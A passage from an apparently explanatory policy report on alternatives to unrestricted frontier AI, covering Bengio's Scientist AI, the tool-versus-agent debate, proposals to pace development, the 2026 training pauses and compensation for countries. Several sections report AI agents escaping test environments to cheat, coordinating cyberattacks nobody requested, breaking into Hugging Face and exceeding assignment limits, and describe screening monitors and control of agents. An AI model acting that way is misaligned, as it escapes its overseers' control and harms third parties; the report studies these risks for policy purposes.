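He would also limit the computing power used to train any model to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's draft imposes a ban. Developers would be liable for harm caused by systems with all three properties, even if the developers had not been careless, which would give companies a financial reason to leave one property out.

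How much people would lose under this rule depends on what counts as "high". If the line is above today's programming agents, they would lose only systems that nobody has built yet, but if it is below them, the rule would take away products that businesses already pay for, and users would know what they had lost.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it C$300 million for researchers, a Berlin office and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend about C$300 million on buildings and equipment every three hours.

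LawZero summarises its main result so far, a mathematical argument, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training would reward the system for theories that explain the data, and never for what happens after it answers, so it would give the system no reason to manipulate its users. To cause serious harm, the system would have to give coordinated false answers to many separate questions, and training penalises such inaccuracy. Bengio's team concludes that, under its assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

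The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The team has only proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers and no working Scientist AI. Only one of the papers included experiments, which found that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity.

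The substitute that companies could offer today is an ordinary frontier model without the ability to act, but it would be trained by the methods that Bengio distrusts. The Scientist AI might be safer, but nobody knows when it will be ready or how well it will work.

### Gwern's argument that agents will win

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people would not be satisfied with tools for long. The argument has five steps:

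1. People want results. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a means to that.
2. A person who has to approve or carry out each step slows the whole process, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster.
3. Some companies and armies will therefore use agents, and they will outcompete those that do not.
4. Agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, try things out and see what happens.
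5. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions. With enough experience, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool.

Suppose a job takes three hours to plan, five to carry out and two to check. A tool that does the planning instantly cuts the total from ten hours to seven. An agent that also carries out the job instantly cuts it to two. But if people need four hours to check work they did not do themselves, the agent's advantage over the tool shrinks from five hours to three.

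### Do people want results or advice?

Programmers can choose between tool-like AI and agents, so their choices are a good test of whether one can substitute for the other. Cursor, a program for writing code, offers both suggestions for the next few lines and an agent that takes on whole tasks. According to its maker, about two and a half times as many people used the suggestions as the agent in March 2025, but by February 2026 twice as many used the agent as the suggestions. That month Anthropic said that its programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, out of about $14 billion for the whole company.

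The evidence is more mixed outside programming. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of Claude conversations, found that the share in which people simply handed over a task rose from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 39 per cent in August. By November, working through a task with Claude had become more common than delegating it, at 52 per cent of conversations to 45. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate much more, and about 77 per cent of their use in August was automated.

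McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Companies clearly want agents, but these figures do not show that those using them are outcompeting the rest.

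### Do people slow agents down?

Faros AI found that code reviews were slower on teams that used AI heavily, which suggests that people do become the bottleneck. But removing people only helps if the agents' work is good enough, and in Kirgis and colleagues' test the researchers rejected the agents' work.

Agents can also do harm that a tool could not do by itself. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) described recent cases in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. That month OpenAI suspended most tool use by its most capable models. Gwern expected fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to use them would remain.

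### Do agents learn better?

Gwern's example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by predicting human players' moves, then surpassed the best humans by playing against itself. Language models have since improved in a similar way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers had raised one model's score on a hard mathematics contest from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent.

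But a model that has learned by acting does not have to act when people use it. DeepSeek's model, for example, only answers questions. Aguirre's rule would allow such a model, so the learning argument barely weakens his proposal. It is a bigger problem for the Scientist AI, because Bengio wants to avoid training a model by having it act. He and his colleagues reply that their system could choose informative experiments without such training and practise on examples generated from its own theories. Nobody has yet built a version that could compete with a frontier model.

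Learning by trial and error might also make a supposed tool behave more like an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. If so, cutting off a model's access to the outside world would make it less dangerous, but it might still have goals.

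### Putting a tool in a loop

Turning a tool into an agent takes little work. A programmer can write a short program that asks the tool what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could do this with the Scientist AI. A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that a tool might recommend this when asked for the best plan to reach a goal, because the best plan may well be to let the AI act as an agent.

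The Scientist AI proposal includes several safeguards. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan from one answer to the next. Users could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, which would stop an election forecast, for example, from affecting the election. A second copy would screen each question and answer and withhold any answer too likely to cause harm.

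Screening becomes harder when the system takes many actions. Suppose the screen allows any action with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm. An agent that took 1,000 independent actions just under that limit would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing serious harm at least once. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.001 per cent, and the screen would have to estimate probabilities that small accurately.

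All of this depends on the developer keeping the safeguards in place. Anyone who stole a copy of the model could remove the screening and build the loop, so Bengio and his co-authors say that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Tool-like AI could also be a harmful substitute. Another post, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, points out that better planning tools could make any agents people later build from them more dangerous.

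### Which benefits survive without autonomy

Most consumers would notice little difference if they had only tool-like AI, because it can provide most of what they ask for. The 2025 study of ChatGPT messages classified about 49 per cent as asking for information or advice and 40 per cent as asking for a piece of work, usually text.

AI's benefit to diagnosis would survive too, because a doctor needs an answer and can order the tests. But some of that benefit may be lost if doctors do not use the answers well. In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not and about 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 could not act, so its higher score came from its answers, but the doctors gained little from them.

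Tool-like AI could partly substitute for agents in research. It could suggest theories, find errors and choose experiments, but people would have to run the experiments. Agents can already do more of the work themselves. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to Bengio's, that starts with an idea and produces a finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. Waiting for people to run each program could waste most of the time saved in mathematics or computer science, but the delay would matter much less in medicine, where a clinical trial takes years.

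| Use | What a tool could provide | What people would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice, tutoring, writing | Almost everything | Very little |
| Diagnosis | Most of it | Answers that doctors ignore |
| Research | Theories, analysis, experiment plans | Fast, unattended experiments |
| Programming | Suggested code and explanations | Finished and tested software |
| Office work and customer service | Drafts | Work done without staff |

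As a rough calculation, suppose agents bring in 60 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 20 per cent of OpenAI's. About $12 billion of the two companies' combined $27 billion for the third quarter of 2026 would then depend on autonomy. If customers would pay half as much for a tool that did the same work less completely, the companies would lose about $6 billion and keep more than three-quarters of their revenue. Narrow AI could cover only about 4 per cent of their revenue.

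Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of its revenue that comes from agents, so the inputs here are guesses. If agents brought in 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 30 per cent of OpenAI's, and customers would pay only a quarter as much for tool-like AI instead, the two companies together would keep just over half of their revenue. Even then, tool-like AI would be a far better substitute than narrow AI for what people buy now.

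Tool-like AI is a much worse substitute for the gains that the most optimistic forecasters expect. If tools did all planning and analysis, and these were 30 per cent of all work, people would still have to do the other 70 per cent, so output could rise by at most 43 per cent. An economy growing 10 percentage points faster than before would pass that limit in about four years. On Acemoglu's low forecast, tools could supply much of the benefit and restricting autonomy would sacrifice little, but on forecasts like GATE's, relying on tools would sacrifice most of the benefit.

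## Slower development as a substitute

Slower development would deliver the same frontier models later, whereas narrow and tool-like AI would replace them with less capable systems. During the delay, people could keep using existing models and would lose only the extra benefit of the new ones. If better models would add a percentage point a year to growth, for example, then by the earlier calculation a one-year delay would reduce output by about 1 per cent in each later year. Supporters call this approach pacing, meaning that developers deliberately slow down without stopping for good.

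A company that slows down alone also loses whatever its rivals gain from the delay. Suppose it would earn 10 a month from a new model and delays it by two months. If every company does the same, it loses at most 20. If it delays alone, and a fifth of its customers switch to a rival for the next ten months, it loses another 20. The rival gains most of that second 20, so delaying alone hurts the company far more than it hurts users.

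### The July letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research, should that become necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories, who eventually numbered 1,386, argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, much as countries in Barrett's model do better by staying out of a treaty. One signatory commented that pacing would work only if it was international.

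A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI also backed the letter as a company.

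On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should start slowing down. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Since then AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

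His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banks already work alongside supervisors from their regulators in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
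3. Those governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Both agreed with the goal, and Altman also accepted the evaluators, but neither accepted a particular limit on speed.

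### What the 2026 pauses stopped

Companies had already slowed parts of their work without any agreement. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused".

| Company | What it held back | How long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Sales of other models |
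| OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Sales of released models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Smaller-scale research, sales and some releases |

Neither company's sales visibly suffered. Both companies' revenue grew strongly in the third quarter, which included OpenAI's summer pause and most of its September one. But customers buy models already on the market, so a training pause can affect sales only later, when the next model is late. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

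OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The agents had managed to move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So even a short pause can make development safer if a company has a specific job to do in it. It is harder to say what researchers would achieve in a year or two, because their problems would be much less well defined than a software flaw.

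OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments in internal tests. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If so, many users lost nothing. Suppose Astra charges $5 for work worth $10 to the user, while Sol charges $1 for slightly worse work worth $9. The user comes out $8 ahead with Sol and $5 ahead with Astra. Only people whose work needs the best model lose by the switch. However, OpenAI's comparison concerns ability and price, and a model nearly as capable as Astra may also be nearly as risky.

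The missing model may have contributed to OpenAI falling short of its revenue target in November, but competition may have too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan website.

Anthropic's latest delay is to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic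 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic delayed anything, because they never saw the original schedule. It does express the belief that something was delayed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It adds that the company released two new models on 9 November, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei publicised the delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Embedded evaluators could check for a delay if they saw the training schedule. Anthropic has begun working with some, but it still decides when its security is good enough to resume.

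### How much time a waiting period buys

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

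Suppose a company needs 120 days of research to build its next model with the help of its newest one, and research goes half as fast with the previous model. If the company must wait 60 days before using the newest model, it completes 30 days' worth of research in that time and needs another 90 days afterward, so the next model arrives after 150 days instead of 120. If the newest model were four times as fast as the previous one, the same wait would cause a 45-day delay. The delay from a waiting period therefore grows with how much the newest model speeds up research.

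Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
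| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, but the longer waiting period would provide less than half of the extra year that Amodei gives as his minimum. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly understates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run that starts in January will use better methods than a run started in November would have.

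Lifland would make the waiting period longer and also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. OpenAI prefers thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to measure, but somebody would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. Lifland thinks such disputed judgements are unavoidable because so little is known about assessing these risks.

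### Leakage to other suppliers

When one company holds back a model, its customers can usually get another. Suppose it withholds its newest model for a year because criminals could misuse it, and a rival releases one as good after two months. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, trail the best models by about four months. A user who would gain 10 units of benefit a month from the new model would lose 120 over the year without a substitute, but loses only 20 if the rival's model will do, or 40 if only an open-weight one will. Criminals can use the same substitutes, so the restriction delays them by only two to four months. And when criminals do get an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it or watch how they use it.

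The dangers of training a model differ from the dangers of its use. If a company stops training a model that it might not be able to control, customers who switch to a rival don't bring that danger back, but the rival's own training may be just as dangerous. For both kinds of danger, a restriction has to cover most of the leading developers to achieve much, and users then face the full delay.

If all American companies slowed down, the nearest alternatives would be Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. A seven-month slowdown would use up that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace, but the article argues that they depend heavily on following American ones. They learn from American models through distillation, and they buy datasets a few months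 later at a fraction of the original price.

The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about half of that lead. If American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy and would slow down too.

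Giving up computing power would also shrink the lead less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more of it. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for roughly three months of the 13-month lead. By this rough rule, American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of that lead.

Companies could instead finish new models on time and release them late. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might hardly change. But a company could still use an unreleased model to build its successor, so the delay would do little to limit recursive self-improvement. Users would go without each new model for the whole delay, while development continued almost as fast as before.

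ChinaTalk's argument is weaker if distillation is already ending. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown will no longer slow them much.

### Objections to pacing

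Some critics expect pacing to lock in the leaders' advantage. If everyone develops at half speed, a company that is six months behind needs a year to reach today's frontier. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI video company, argues that rules written with the leading companies would let them "close the club". He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulator. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a commercial motive for pacing, since spending billions on a race may not appeal to investors.

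Whether pacing favours the leaders depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leaders and lets others catch up. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionately more, so they could favour the leaders unless the law exempts companies below a certain size. Amodei's proposal would at least not shield the leaders from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with the new law, and would let states set stricter rules.

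A second problem is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If AI companies agree to slow down, their customers get worse models than competition would have given them, and consumers have already brought an antitrust suit. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals takes less legal risk, but leakage is also worst in that case. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid both the antitrust problem and the leakage.

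President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This suggests he fears that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead. China's foreign ministry also objected. Beijing regards the plan as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

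Each has a point about a different version of pacing. A slowdown by American companies alone would probably reduce their lead, though on ChinaTalk's figures it would not eliminate it. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China and on distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That combination would help preserve the American lead, but China has little reason to accept such a deal unless it gets something in return. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreement on the pace of development.

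Lifland objects that pacing without China gains too little time. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and the American lead is much shorter. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei expects careful development to make the risks "very small" and mentions international agreement much less. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of research would solve it, the American lead might be nearly long enough, but if it takes ten years, only an agreement with China could allow enough time.

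Progress might also jump when a pause ends, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 against the first calls for a pause. Suppose developers may not train larger models for a year but keep buying chips and improving their methods. If their computing power doubles, and better methods cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third, the first model after the pause can use six times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers might have reached that level in two steps of about two and a half times each, and could have studied the model in between.

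The jump would bring developers back to roughly where they would have been anyway, so a pause does not make dangerous models arrive sooner. It might still make them harder to handle, because researchers would have had less practice with models almost as capable. Amodei would reply that existing models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which was not true in 2023. Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay suggests that Belrose is right about pauses that stop only large training runs, since developers recover almost all of the lost time. Her objection applies less to waiting periods and caps on research computing power because they also slow the improvement in methods, but chips would still pile up unless companies bought fewer of them.

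## Compensating countries for restrictions on AI

A long slowdown would need the agreement of China and of many smaller countries, where developers could otherwise move their data centres. Some of these governments will want something in return. Several proposals for AI borrow from the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund or from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology.

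### Who would have a claim

Countries without frontier developers would lose access to the better models their people could have used, and the chance to build a frontier AI industry of their own. Most never had much chance of building one. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that the computing power for one training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. How much these countries would lose as users depends on how many of their people could have used the models. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Many poor countries would therefore probably forgo a smaller share of their output during a short pause than rich ones would.

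China has more to lose because its developers are close behind the American ones. A restriction could take away its chance to overtake them, and with it some military and political power that money cannot easily replace. Compensation would also be expensive, since one per cent of China's output is nearly $200 billion a year.

The United States would lose the most revenue, but no other country is likely to compensate it, so it would have to decide that Chinese restraint and a lower risk of catastrophe were worth the loss. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would lose sales of chips and the machines that make them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI that includes quotas on chip production.

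A quota does not necessarily reduce a chipmaker's profit. Suppose a company sells 100 chips at 10 each and they cost 5 each to make, for a profit of 500. If a quota cuts its sales to 60 and buyers bid the price up to 15, its profit rises to 600. But a ban on large training runs would also reduce demand. If the company sold 60 chips and the price stayed at 10, its profit would be only 300, and its government could claim the lost 200 as compensation.

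### What each proposal would hand over

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the United States and its allies lead a group of countries that commit to regulating dangerous frontier models at home, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and keeping advanced chips and cloud computing from countries that refuse to join. He bases the plan on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

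O'Keefe describes the shared benefits as compensation for the other two commitments. Recipients could choose among cheaper use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. A country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models. The plan combines payments with a penalty, as the ozone treaty did, but does not specify how much anyone would pay. It would not restrict models that lack dangerous capabilities, so members would give up less than under a general pause.

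Dennis and colleagues set out a range of options instead of a treaty. Governments or companies could share computing power, data and other resources for building AI, or they could share access to finished models or part of the profits. They recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services, because these add little risk. Donors could fund both without any agreement on AI, but the help would give a government no reason to accept a restriction unless it were conditional on accepting one.

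Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A threshold of 1 per cent of world output would be about $1.2 trillion a year. Even the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is less than a tenth of that, so neither would owe anything yet.

Restricting more capable models would also hold back the profits that the Windfall Clause is meant to share. The clause therefore insures countries against AI making a few companies enormously rich, but does little for countries that lose because AI develops more slowly. Companies also might not keep such a promise. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025.

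### Money, models, computing power or weights

The forms of payment differ in how useful they are, how easily the giver can withdraw them, and how much dangerous capability they spread.

| Payment | What the recipient gains | Can the giver withdraw it? | Dangerous capability it spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Anything on sale | Only future payments | Little, if chips stay under control |
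| Use of models on the developer's servers | Immediate use, without its own data centres | Yes, at any time | Some, but the developer can filter and monitor use |
| Cloud computing power | The means to build or adapt models | Yes | More, but the provider can check what customers run |
| Chips | The same, with more independence | Hardly | Much, if the recipient trains models in secret |
| Model weights | Lasting use and freedom to modify the model | No | Most, since users can remove safeguards and make copies |

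Access to models can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year in January 2025, at least a fifth of the average person's yearly income in a low-income country. If 20 million people each valued a subscription at $100 a year, and serving each of them cost the developer $60 a year, free subscriptions for all of them would cost the developer $1.2 billion a year and be worth $2 billion to the recipients. But many of these people could already use a free version, so only the improvement over that version counts as compensation.

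A country compensated with server access bears the risk of a broken promise, because the developer can cut off access after the country has accepted the restriction. Compensating it with chips or weights instead shifts the risk to the giver. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep them. Chips with built-in limits on their use might reduce this risk, but Dennis and colleagues note that such limits need much more research.

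Sharing technology could also make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which helping a country that is behind narrows the gap, so that country may join a race it would otherwise have avoided. This is a particular problem when compensating China. Money would be safer than technology, but China needs money less.

### An illustrative bill

Suppose a country with an output of $1 trillion loses one percentage point of growth because of a one-year restriction. By the earlier calculation, that costs it about $10 billion a year, or about $100 billion in all if AI's boost to growth would have lasted ten years.

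Few international funds pay out anything like $10 billion a year, even to all their recipients together.

| Payment | Amount | Share of one year's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, per year, to more than 100 countries | About $5 billion | 50% |
| Multilateral Fund, all payments up to 2025 | $3.9 billion | 39% |
| US pledge for AI in developing countries, 2024 | $100 million | 1% |
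| US Export-Import Bank financing for AI exports, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | 0.08% |

Compensating every developing country except China on the same basis would cost roughly $270 billion a year. Rich countries together gave a little over $200 billion in foreign aid in 2024. The United Nations asks them to give 0.7 per cent of national income, and only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023.

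The appropriate compensation could be much less than $10 billion. If only 37 per cent of the country's people were online and its gains from AI were proportionally smaller, it would lose $3.7 billion a year. If half of those gains came from existing models, the loss would fall to less than $2 billion. The amount depends even more on the growth forecast. The original $10 billion would become $0.7 billion under Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 percentage points, and $100 billion under a forecast of 10 points.

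The country would also benefit if the restriction made AI safer. If it has 100 million people, and a life is again worth $1 million, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $100 billion to it, as much as it lost over ten years. But it would receive that benefit even if it stayed out, as long as the leading countries kept to the restriction, so its government could still demand the full $10 billion a year in compensation.

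Payers also have little reason to pay in proportion to a country's loss, since they would get more for their money from countries that could host forbidden data centres. American policy advice already follows this logic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended working with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power (CNAS, 2025). A poor country without reliable electricity could lose a good deal of future growth and still have little to bargain with.

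### What governments offered in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times this year, mostly about avoiding accidents. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, they agreed in September to hold a dialogue by November on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said the United States led in AI by at least a year and that "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

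When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement required neither side to give up much, so neither needed compensation.

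Trump came closest to making an offer in a television interview that week. He suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a repost. He does not seem to have asked China to restrict anything in return. Three days before the meeting, his administration announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so these countries may come to depend more on American companies for computing power.

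China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative promised smaller countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products. O'Keefe expects his plan to compete with Chinese offers that come with fewer conditions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could negotiate terms in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but warn that UN talks often move too slowly for AI.

### Objections, and what the proposals answer

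Many governments would doubt that the promised benefits would arrive. Rich countries have often missed their aid targets, and under a restriction recipients would lose something at once but might wait years for the benefits. Legally binding pledges would help, and Dennis and colleagues think the Windfall Clause would be more credible if companies accepted it before they had large profits to protect. O'Keefe proposes letting recipients help write the terms, but admits that many developing countries think the nuclear agency's similar programmes fell short of their promises.

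Countries that provide access can also use it to apply pressure. A health ministry that had built its services around a foreign model would be worse off losing it than if it had never used it. Dennis and colleagues worry that leading countries could restrict technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Cash avoids most of this problem because other countries cannot take back money already received. *Chips for Peace* cannot avoid it, since members would punish cheating by cutting off access. O'Keefe suggests procedures to keep powerful members from acting alone, which would at least make it harder for one government to cut off another.

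The hardest objection to answer is that a restriction might lock in the leaders' advantage. The Soviet Union made this charge against the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 when it was the only country with atomic bombs. An international authority would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to accept those controls before it had a bomb of its own. It demanded that the United States give up its bombs first, and tested its own in 1949.

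*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's technological lead. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly to Cold War tension, secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics. A fairer plan might therefore have failed too.

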